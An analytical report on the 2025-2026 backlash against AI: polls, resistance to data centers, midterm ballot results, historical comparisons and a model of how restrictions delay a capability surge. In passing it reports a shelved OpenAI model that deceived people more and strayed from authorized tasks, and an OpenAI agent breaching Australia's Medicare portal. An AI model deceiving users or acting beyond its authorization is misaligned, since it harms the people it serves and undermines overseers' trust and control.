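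Also in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterward, and in October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading laboratories. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". On September 29 he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, a promise that nobody outside the companies can enforce.

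The warnings hardly changed the opinions that pollsters were already tracking. In February, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A similar question in Labow's poll in late September got 64 percent. The share expecting more harm than good from AI was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September. Perhaps most people who were open to worrying about AI were already worried. A trigger event can still matter by making an issue a higher priority for people, which these questions would not measure, or by giving politicians a reason to act later.

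That month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. No court, agency or boycott forced the decision, so it does not count as backlash. Fear of another scandal weeks after Coxon's resignation may have made the choice easier, but the faults themselves gave OpenAI reason to wait. The delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

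### Users who fought to keep a model

The AI protest that succeeded most quickly was an effort to keep an AI model available. In August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours thousands of people complained online, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts that shared a hashtag. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it, often for work. Posts that described losing a choice also tended to discuss users' rights, although this is only a correlation. The posts came from 381 accounts, about four posts each, so the posters may well be a vocal minority.

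The protesters were asking one company, OpenAI, to restore GPT-4o, which was easy for it to do and pleased people who already used ChatGPT. The protesters were also defending the model that Adam Raine had used and that his parents had sued over, blaming it for his death. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

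## Local opposition to AI data centers since 2023

AI models run in data centers, large buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity and often need water for cooling. Ohio residents get no vote on whether OpenAI releases its next model, but a company that wants to build a data center there usually needs permission from a town council or county board. Residents can speak at that body's meetings, sue it and vote out its members. Data centers therefore gave opponents of AI veto points, stages at which a project can be blocked, which most of them had lacked. By late 2026 opponents had won bans or pauses in hundreds of places, but there was little sign that they had slowed AI itself.

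### Why residents can stop a building

A developer usually needs the local government to rezone the land and a utility to connect the site to the grid. A state utility commission typically decides what the utility can charge and which customers pay for new lines and power plants. Large generators and heavy water use may also require state permits. Many of these decisions involve a public hearing, so opponents who lose at one stage can try again at the next.

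In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer Natelli Investments planned a campus of six buildings that would have used 250 megawatts, about as much electricity as 200,000 homes. Residents petitioned, protested and spoke at public meetings about water, air quality and costs. Natelli withdrew its applications in early 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*), though the company blamed changes to zoning rules.

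Local officials often share residents' opposition or fear losing their votes. In CLOSUP's *Board/council support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*, a survey of Michigan's local governments, 65 percent of respondents said most of their board or council would oppose a large data center nearby, while 7 percent said most would support one. Township respondents reported majority opposition more often than city respondents, at 71 percent compared with 45 percent.

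As with nuclear plants, the neighbors have far more at stake than the scattered customers who benefit. Unlike Uber's riders, those customers have little reason to defend a local project, because a service like ChatGPT can run from another state if their town turns away a data center. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 60 percent of heavy AI users opposed a data center in their area, almost the same as the 64 percent among people who had not used AI in the past month. The heavy users were much more hopeful about AI's effect on the country than those who had not.

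### From scattered fights to more than 500 bans and pauses

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, with groups in every state but Hawaii. Developers were expanding beyond established areas such as Northern Virginia into rural places that had no experience with data centers, and in some towns a rumor was enough to start a campaign. Rogelberg notes that some supporters of data centers blamed the opposition on Chinese money, for which there is little evidence. The count then barely grew, reaching 843 in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Most places with a project to oppose may already have had a group by then, or a more thorough search may partly explain the earlier jump.

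State legislatures were harder to win over. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that lawmakers filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026 and that proposals for statewide moratoria appeared in 14 states. In June, *As data center worries grow* (Collins, 2026) reported that state bills were struggling to pass while towns and councils were succeeding. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. Communities then turned to ballot measures, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. The veto made little practical difference because developers planned less than 5 megawatts of data centers in the state.

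New York became the first state with a moratorium. Its legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers, and Governor Kathy Hochul launched the moratorium in July 2026. In early August, Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reported that governors and lawmakers elsewhere were hesitant to follow. But in Texas, a much bigger market for data centers, Republican governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections statewide and ordered an audit, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). By April, companies had asked the main Texas grid operator to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large new users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Texas had good reason to pause with that many requests even without protests, so this is a less clear case of backlash than New York's moratorium.

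Most of the restrictions came from towns, cities and counties. Scripps News reported on October 7, 2026, that nearly 500 communities across the country had paused data centers (*Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*), and Tom's Hardware put the total above 500 before the November elections (*AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*). In California, local governments had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, pauses or bans since June (Ortiz, 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*).

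These totals overstate how much building the restrictions prevented, because many of the places had no project to stop. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached its neighbors, although it had received no proposal. Superior, Wisconsin, paused construction for a year after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Minnesota. Bans are also concentrated in metropolitan areas, while about two-thirds of new facilities are planned for rural ones (Tilton, 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). Most pauses are temporary, to give officials time to write rules, though Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that runs through 2031.

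### What people object to

Gallup first asked Americans about data centers in March 2026, when 71 percent opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Forty-eight percent were strongly opposed and 23 percent somewhat opposed, while 20 percent were somewhat in favor and 7 percent strongly in favor. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, compares this with the 53 percent who opposed a nuclear plant in their area. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

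Question wording has some effect on the results. Gallup offered no neutral answer, but the Annenberg survey did, and a quarter of respondents chose it, while 61 percent opposed a local data center and 14 percent supported one. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, with wording close to Gallup's, found 65 percent opposed. People can also oppose a nearby data center without wanting to stop them altogether. In Ohio, however, 71 percent supported a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

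In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to data centers rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. General views of AI did not measurably change in that time, so opposition to data centers seems to have grown separately from concern about AI.

In a follow-up Gallup survey, half of the opponents of data centers mentioned their use of resources, mainly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Objections to AI itself accounted for most of the rest. Opponents of AI thus gained allies who may not care much about AI, but a company could satisfy some of those allies by using less water or paying for its own power plant.

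### The midterm elections of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted tighter limits won 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Granville and Urbana, banned all data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Including votes earlier in the year, the side that wanted tighter limits won 46 of 47 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

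Few people voted on the local measures, however. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) counts about 266,000 votes, or around 6,000 per measure, with 77 percent for restriction. Its publisher, More Perfect Union, campaigns on the issue. Measures mostly reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organized, so the results are better evidence of opinion in those places than in the country as a whole. Some of the questions in Illinois were only advisory.

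Several new governors may have more effect. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine called for statewide pauses, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Pingree replaces the governor who vetoed Maine's ban. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had asked Abbott, whom she defeated, to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet. Georgia's Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates the state's electric utilities, for the first time since 1996, which gives them a veto point in a state where developers are building heavily.

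The AI industry had spent a lot to get a friendlier result. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Rival groups that want stricter safety rules also spent heavily. By late June the two sides had spent about $50 million across 35 elections and achieved very little, Fortune (2026) reported.

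The AI industry did no better in the general election. Its super PACs' biggest bet, on South Carolina's Republican senator, lost (Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Annie Andrews, who won, had run ads calling the senator "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White (2026)) counts AI and cryptocurrency money together and finds that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. If each race had been an independent coin toss, a side would win three or fewer about 7 percent of the time. But the races were not independent, because a national swing against one party can decide many of them at once.

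That swing is the main reason not to credit these results to data centers. Democrats won control of Congress, and voters were also angry about prices, corruption and President Trump. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then had records of favoring AI. That figure means little without the same one for the Republicans who won, since Republicans in Congress generally favor data centers. The Daily Yonder reported that having a data center nearby had a mixed effect on the vote in rural counties.

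Candidates also deliberately tied data centers to the cost of living. In ads, Andrews accused the senator of caring more about Trump's data center than about people's expenses. Someone who voted for Andrews because of an electricity bill was voting on both issues, and no exit poll could cleanly separate them. The ballot measures are better evidence because they asked only about data centers. The results show that voters wanted limits, but not that the limits will reduce total computing.

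### How many projects did opponents stop?

Data Center Watch counted 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, roughly matching its total for all of 2025. In the second quarter it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion. Heatmap Pro, another tracker, counts only cancellations caused by local opposition and gets much smaller numbers, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives third-quarter figures from Relae, which also counts cancellations that followed community pushback.

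| Period | Counted by | What it counts | Projects | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Heatmap | Cancellations | 2 | – |
| 2024 | Heatmap | Cancellations | 6 | – |
| 2025 | Heatmap | Cancellations | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| July–September 2025 | Relae | Cancellations | 7 | – |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
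| July–September 2026 | Relae | Cancellations | 16 | $64 billion |

The numbers for 2026 drop from 75 to 45 to 16, but the last one leaves out delays, so the drop does not mean that opposition faded. Data Center Watch, unlike Heatmap and Relae, would count a project delayed two months by an extra hearing. Data Center Watch's quarterly figures may also overlap, because opponents can delay a project in one quarter and block it in the next. The dollar amounts come from developers' plans, which can be very optimistic.

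Of Relae's 16 cancellations, seven were formal denials by local governments, four resulted from zoning bans, and five were withdrawals by developers. The denials and bans are clear vetoes. Withdrawals are harder to interpret because a developer that has run out of money may prefer to blame local opposition.

TechSpot reports that the second-quarter disruptions amounted to more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in those months. The share is probably lower across the whole industry, because an organization that studies political risk is more likely to notice a project once opposition has started.

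At Heatmap's last count, around the start of 2026, activists or residents were contesting at least 99 of 770 planned projects. Heatmap estimates that about 40 percent of projects facing sustained opposition eventually fail. If that rate applied to all 99, opponents would stop about 40 projects, or 5 percent of the total. Gizmodo also cites Peter Freed, a former energy strategy director at Meta, who expected only about a tenth of projects then in progress ever to be finished. If both estimates are right, most failures would have causes other than opposition.

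Opposition grew faster than construction plans in 2025. Cancellations counted by Heatmap quadrupled that year. *‘A bend in the trajectory’* (Munis, 2026) cites figures from the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie showing that the capacity of planned data centers grew about 2.6 times, to 241 gigawatts. Opponents stopped 4.7 gigawatts, only about 2 percent of that capacity.

### Shortages, speculation and real delays

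In early 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the large data centers due that year would open late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. Latitude Media (2026) reports that companies planned at least 16 gigawatts worldwide for 2026 but had begun building only 5. One of Sightline's analysts called community resistance "now a true material driver of attrition". But Sightline had counted only nine cancellations, and a quarter of the year's 140 projects had not disclosed how they would get electricity. In 2025, before the surge in local bans, 26 percent of projects were already late.

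Some news outlets turned this into a claim that half of American data centers faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centers through local filings and satellite images, wrote a scornful reply in June, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They argue that Sightline took developers' announcements at face value. Many of the late projects had no customer, no financing and no equipment on order, so they were never going to open in 2026. One company announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas, with the first part due in 2026, but satellite images showed no construction.

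SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by only about 1 percent for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those that other firms build to rent out. Knuhtsen and colleagues also dismiss the moratoria adopted by then because they covered places with little or nothing planned. Four Indiana counties with moratoria, for example, had no data centers.

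SemiAnalysis's argument is convincing for 2026 but weaker for later years. Its 2026 forecast already excluded speculative projects, so opposition that stops such projects could not change it, but some of them would have supplied capacity in 2028 or 2030. The analysis also predates New York's moratorium, Abbott's order in Texas and many of the local bans. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting rival estimates, though its method of checking individual sites is clearly better than adding up press releases.

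Local opposition delayed Project Jupiter, a huge data center campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that was to run on its own gas turbines, with Oracle as the customer. The state environment department received about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing and postponed its decision on the turbines by three months. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still needed a new gas pipeline. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review after the pipeline company failed to get a historic preservation clearance in time. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029.

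Even here, opposition was only part of the problem. The developer had applied for emissions limits just under the threshold for stricter review, and officials doubted it could meet them. It also had not secured the turbines. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that local opposition seldom stops a well-funded project of this size but can add months at each step, which can make the project miss a contract deadline.

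Shortages of electrical equipment and grid capacity affect nearly every data center developer. Several major equipment manufacturers are fully booked on their main lines for three or four years, and a new grid connection takes seven to ten years in some metropolitan areas. Wood Mackenzie found that developers added 25 gigawatts to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. Its analyst Ben Hertz-Shargel attributed the slowdown to the limits of the grid.

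Equipment shortages also reduce the effect of local bans. Suppose suppliers can equip 20 gigawatts of data centers a year, and developers have suitable sites for 60. If towns block a third of the sites, 40 gigawatts' worth remain, and companies still build 20. The transformers meant for a blocked site go to the next buyer. Bans would reduce the total only if they removed more than two-thirds of the sites. Real sites are less interchangeable than this, and a company pushed to a second choice may pay more or wait longer for power. But as long as equipment is scarcer than land, blocking a data center in one town will usually move it elsewhere without reducing the total number built.

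Developers now often withdraw before a formal vote, so that opponents elsewhere cannot point to a public defeat, and then apply in a friendlier county. They also try to buy goodwill, much as Japan did in the towns near its nuclear reactors. Microsoft put $31 million into a water recycling system in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. In January 2026 the company announced a plan to limit its data centers' effects on their neighbors, a day after Trump said that Americans should not pay higher electricity bills because of data centers. Building a private gas plant lets a developer avoid waiting for a grid connection, but it can provoke opposition to the plant itself, as it did in New Mexico.

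### Has the build-out slowed?

If opposition had already slowed AI, companies should be opening less data center capacity than before, or at least growing more slowly. Sightline's 16 gigawatts for 2026 was nearly three times what the industry had built in 2025, which implies a little under 6 gigawatts that year. If half of the 16 gigawatts slipped, the remaining 8 would be about 40 percent more than the year before. Additions would fall only if nearly everything not yet under construction in early 2026 missed the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline's figure for construction is far too low, because the two biggest builders alone had more than 5 gigawatts in progress. They found in June that deliveries were accelerating.

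Sales of AI chips show no slowdown either. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, about double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. About 93 percent of it came from data center sales. Chip sales are an imperfect measure because Nvidia sells worldwide and customers can buy chips before they have a powered building to put them in. But customers would be unlikely to keep doubling their orders if they had nowhere to install the chips.

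AI models also kept improving. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. Better training methods can raise the score without new data centers, so a local ban might take a long time to affect it.

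None of the three measures shows a slowdown, although growth might have been faster without opposition. The measures also mostly reflect decisions made before the backlash. A data center can take more than four years from the purchase of land to delivery, so many of those that opened in 2026 got their sites when Heatmap was counting a handful of cancellations a year. Openings in 2026 are therefore a poor measure of the effect of that year's bans, just as reactor openings in 1988 were a poor measure of the effect of Chernobyl. If the bans slow AI, the effect will probably not show before about 2028. It will be easiest to recognize if power and transformers have become easier to get by then but approved sites have not.

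## How quickly resistance formed and took effect

Hollywood's writers won limits on AI ten months after ChatGPT's release, while social media existed for almost 22 years before a democracy barred a large group of people from it. Such contrasts are easy to manipulate, because someone who picks the dates after seeing the history can make resistance to nearly any technology look fast or slow. A fair comparison needs the same rule for choosing dates in all five cases.

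Response time here means the time from when the contested product first reached customers to the first restriction that covered at least a whole country or industry, lasted more than a few months, and was hard for companies to ignore. These criteria exclude the defeat of the Bodega Bay reactor, which was a single plant; Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT; and the 2010 order against UberCab, which kept operating.

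| Technology | First commercial use | Formation time | Binding time | First measurable slowdown | Deciding veto point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (United States) | 1957 | About 5 years | 14 years (1971) | 1975, in orders, mostly for commercial reasons | Courts, then the licensing agency | Orders stopped for decades |
| GM crops (Europe) | 1996 | Opponents organized about 10 years earlier | Under 1 year (1997) | 1998, when EU approvals stopped | National governments and supermarkets | Redirected to feed and fiber, with farming displaced to the Americas |
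| Ride-hailing | 2010 | 4 months | 4–5 years (Germany, 2014–15) | After 2018, in New York | German courts, New York's city council | Kept growing, but with licensed drivers in most of western Europe |
| Social media | 2004 | 2½ years | Almost 22 years (Australia, 2025) | None in total use | National parliament | Kept growing, with limits for children |
| AI chatbots | 2022 | 1–2 months | 10 months (2023) | None by late 2026 | Unions, and local governments for data centers | Still growing fast |

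The slowdown dates are the least reliable. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that reactors got cheaper as utilities built more of them until about 1970, when costs began to rise. Dating the American slowdown from then would put it five years before orders fell. But the Calvert Cliffs ruling of July 1971 came too late to have started the rise. Costs also rose, though more gently, in France, where opponents had almost nowhere to take their objections. Backlash is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change from falling to rising costs.

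### How the dating rule changes the ranking

| Technology | Main rule | Clock starts at first organized opposition | Clock stops at first measurable slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 14 years | About 9 years | 18 years |
| GM crops | Under 1 year | More than 10 years | 2 years |
| Ride-hailing | 4–5 years | About 4 years | 8 years |
| Social media | 22 years | 19 years | No slowdown yet |
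| AI chatbots | 10 months | 8 months | No slowdown yet |

The timing for GM crops changes the most with the choice of starting date. European activists had been working on the issue for a decade before there were any products to boycott, though the defeat appears sudden under the main rule. Starting the clock with China's virus-resistant tobacco in 1992 would give a binding time of about five years.

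The figure for AI also depends on the starting date and on which restrictions count. OpenAI began selling access to an earlier model, GPT-3, in 2020, and counting from then puts the writers' contract more than three years after the start. The contract also limits what studios do with AI, not how much AI anyone builds. New York's 2026 pause on data centers comes closer to limiting how much is built, and it came three years and eight months after the original starting date, but it covers only one state and so fails the main rule. The claim that society reacted to AI with record speed therefore depends on the contract.

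### Why some fights moved faster

The quickest restrictions came from organizations that already existed. In 2023 the Writers Guild already had members and experience with strikes, and its contract was about to expire. Greenpeace had offices, donors and friendly officials across Europe before the first GM soybeans shipped. Social media faced no equivalent organization. Its critics in 2006 were mostly users who disliked a new feature, and parents did not become a serious political force until after 2021.

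GM campaigners also used tactics from the antinuclear movement, and AI protesters have studied the GM campaign. PauseAI lists 14 protests between May and November 2023, including two that were not officially its own. The first was outside Google DeepMind's London office on May 19, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Borrowed tactics seem to help resistance form sooner more than they help it take effect sooner, because a group can copy a march in a week but can't gain a minister's support that way.

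A visible site also helps resistance form, because opponents can contest its permits. Nuclear reactors had visible sites from the start, but few people associated chatbots with a physical site until data centers came to their towns.

Trigger events matter less than their fame suggests. The Calvert Cliffs ruling came almost eight years before Three Mile Island, and no accident preceded the writers' strike. In June 2025 Waging Nonviolence (2025) argued that AI safety had no mass movement partly because there had been no such event, and that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". Polls already suggested otherwise, with half of Americans more concerned than excited, but the article was right that their grievances were fragmented. A year later, opposition to data centers had brought many of those people together without a disaster. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*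 describes a London march past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, where PauseAI's leader told the crowd that they disagreed about a great deal but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

Users who defend a technology counteract resistance to it. Uber's riders delayed New York's cap by three years, and Facebook's users made a general ban unthinkable. AI's users have not yet defended the industry in the same way.

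Five cases are too few for a statistical test to separate about as many explanations. Existing organizations look like the strongest factor, mainly because they also explain the unusual case of GM crops, where the binding time was shorter than the time opponents had already spent organizing.

### Famous fights are a biased sample

This report includes all five technologies because people fought over them. They can help explain how resistance works, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often it succeeds.

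The best-known research has the same problem. Korzekwa's summary covers three cases that AI Impacts chose because someone had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back. The cases are nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Challenge trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines.

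His main doubt is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. A cooler planet benefits everybody, so no company can charge for it, and Pfizer might not have sold many more doses if trials had been faster. If he is right, the cases show only that people can leave a technology alone when nobody stands to make much money from it, which is a much weaker finding. AI companies, by contrast, clearly expect to capture a large share of the value they create.

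Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for technologies that more closely resembled AI, with powerful commercial or military backers and opponents who feared a catastrophe. He then estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
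| End of Harvard's geoengineering test in Sweden | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on GM approvals | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move toward a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| End of SPICE, a British geoengineering test | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons program | 1–15 |

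Harrison acknowledges that these are his own judgments after two to four hours of research per case. He has also taken part in AI protests, and he searched for cases in which protest might have mattered, so failed protests were unlikely to be included. Even so, several of his estimates of the protests' effects are modest. If Germany's phase-out was nearly certain with the protests, his estimate implies that it was at least 70 percent likely without them.

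The SPICE case shows how easily a campaign can get too much credit. Scientists announced the test in September 2011 and postponed it on September 26. Later that day, a campaign group published an open letter against it, which more than 50 organizations eventually signed. The project ended the following April, and its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. In a list of protests and cancellations, this would count as a win for the campaign, even though the postponement came before the letter. Fear of a protest may still have influenced the decision to postpone.

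Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies almost always spread. Harrison replies that they can still be delayed for a long time, since the Ottoman Empire, one of Suleyman's own examples, had no printing press until 1727. This is a good reply because even a one-year pause would be a big change in a surge that might last two years, whatever happens by 2100.

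Calestous Juma, who taught innovation policy at Harvard, covered a longer period in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), with chapters on technologies including coffee, printing, margarine, tractors, refrigeration and recorded music. He also chose his cases because they had caused controversy. He argued that people mostly resist losing something, and seldom resist novelty for its own sake. Margarine is his best example of a restriction that lasted for decades without stopping the product. Dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax it in 1886, the tax survived until 1950, and by the end of that decade Americans were eating more margarine than butter. By contrast, a GM salmon had no customers to complain about the delay while it waited about twenty years for American approval.

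*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, lists the main technologies of the past century to show how much changed. The list was made for another purpose, but it gives a rough check on how often resistance forms. About twenty of the technologies are civilian, and organized opponents restricted at least six of those in some large market: nuclear power, GM crops, oral contraceptives, fracking, offshore drilling and social media. Opponents stopped none of the six worldwide. Penicillin, transistor radios and GPS met hardly any resistance. Nanotechnology, which is not on the list, also met hardly any. It drew plenty of attention in the 2000s, but *Go Mobilize* notes that the coverage was mostly favorable and the public stayed calm.

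So perhaps a third of major technologies run into a binding restriction somewhere. That count is crude, and its bias is the opposite of Harrison's, because a list of the century's great inventions would leave out any technology that opponents stopped in its first year.

### How long would a capability surge last?

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimates how long AI would take to advance from an "automated coder", which could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly every mental task. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gives a 30 percent chance that this takes less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it takes less than three. His model's estimates were 26 and 43 percent, but he raised both, mostly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider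 economy.

A 2026 update from the AI Futures Project lowered the estimated probability of the very fastest versions of the surge, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. The update also clarified that its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier documents had implied an allowance for such slowdowns, but the forecasters admitted that they had not thought much about it and that some had assumed the opposite. The estimates therefore describe the surge as it would be without a backlash.

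Forethought describes a broader and longer change, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, which it considers likely if nobody agrees to slow down. It estimates a roughly even chance that AI systems improving their own software would keep progress accelerating. Politics would not speed up to match, and Forethought compares the result to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the usual pace, twenty years of ordinary progress would happen in the two years that Europe's new gene-editing law takes to apply.

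Based on Lifland's odds, a restriction that takes ten months from the start of a surge has at least a 70 percent chance of arriving before the surge ends. The chance is less than 40 percent for one that takes four or five years, as with Uber in Germany. Restrictions as slow as those on nuclear technology and social media would come too late even for Forethought's decade-long surge.

All these estimates are shaky. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Project's model because changing one assumption can move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that its 40 pages of modeling did not sufficiently stress how crude the results were. The same objection applies to most of this literature and to the comparison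 above.

Another problem is that the time to a binding restriction is measured from a product's launch, but AI's opponents have been organizing since 2023. For a surge, the relevant measure is the time from its start until a restriction takes effect.

### A simple model of the delay

The following model is an illustration, and its inputs are invented. Suppose capability has to double N times, and each doubling takes d months, so that an uninterrupted surge lasts Nd months. A restriction takes effect L months after the start and cuts the growth rate by a fraction f until the end. When it arrives, Nd − L months of work remain at the old speed. At the new speed that work takes (Nd − L)/(1 − f) months. Subtracting the original time gives

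delay = (Nd − L) × f/(1 − f), if L is less than Nd

If L is at least Nd, there is no delay. With six doublings of four months each, the surge lasts 24 months and makes AI 64 times as capable on whatever scale is doubling. The table gives the delay in months.

| Restriction takes effect after | Growth cut by a quarter (f = 0.25) | Growth cut by half (f = 0.5) | Growth cut by three-quarters (f = 0.75) |
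|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| 12 months | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 18 months | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 24 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a surge would otherwise last 24 months, a rule that halves growth after 6 months delays its end by 18 months, as does a rule that cuts growth by three-quarters after 18 months. Opponents can therefore get the same delay from a weaker rule if it takes effect early enough. Once the surge has ended at 24 months, even a total ban has no effect on it.

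Long delays require very strong restrictions. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments push superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. In this model, with L at 6 months, a ten-year delay requires an f of about 0.87, which cuts growth to roughly an eighth of its former rate. No restriction in the five cases slowed a technology that much worldwide.

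The result depends heavily on the assumption that all doublings take the same time. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, earlier work by the same forecasters, projected that progress would speed up as AI took over the research. In its central case, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first of the six takes four months, the whole surge then lasts just under 12 months instead of 24, and a restriction at 12 months comes too late. In the newer model's central case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last if only research judgment improves. The surge then lasts almost 40 months, and halving growth at month 24 still adds nearly 16 months. Both ratios come from models of how much AI speeds up research, so applying them to capability in general is speculative.

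The model also treats f as the cut in total growth after any displacement, which favors opponents. L must include the wait before a rule has any effect, which could be years for a ban on new data centers.

### Why organizing early shortens the wait

L is the total time people take to notice the surge, organize, win a decision and see it carried out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these steps take 3, 9, 6 and 6 months. L is then 24 months, and a restriction that halves growth causes no delay. If a movement already exists, the nine months of organizing disappear, L falls to 15 months, and the delay is 9 months. If an agency also has the legal power to act without a new law, L falls to 9 months and the delay rises to 15.

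The real cases fit this fairly well. A California agency took six days to bar Waymo from the state's freeways and 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits, because it already controlled both. Germany suspended its reactor extensions within three days of the Fukushima accident, after more than 35 years of antinuclear organizing. But five months after an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, the government was still discussing new rules.

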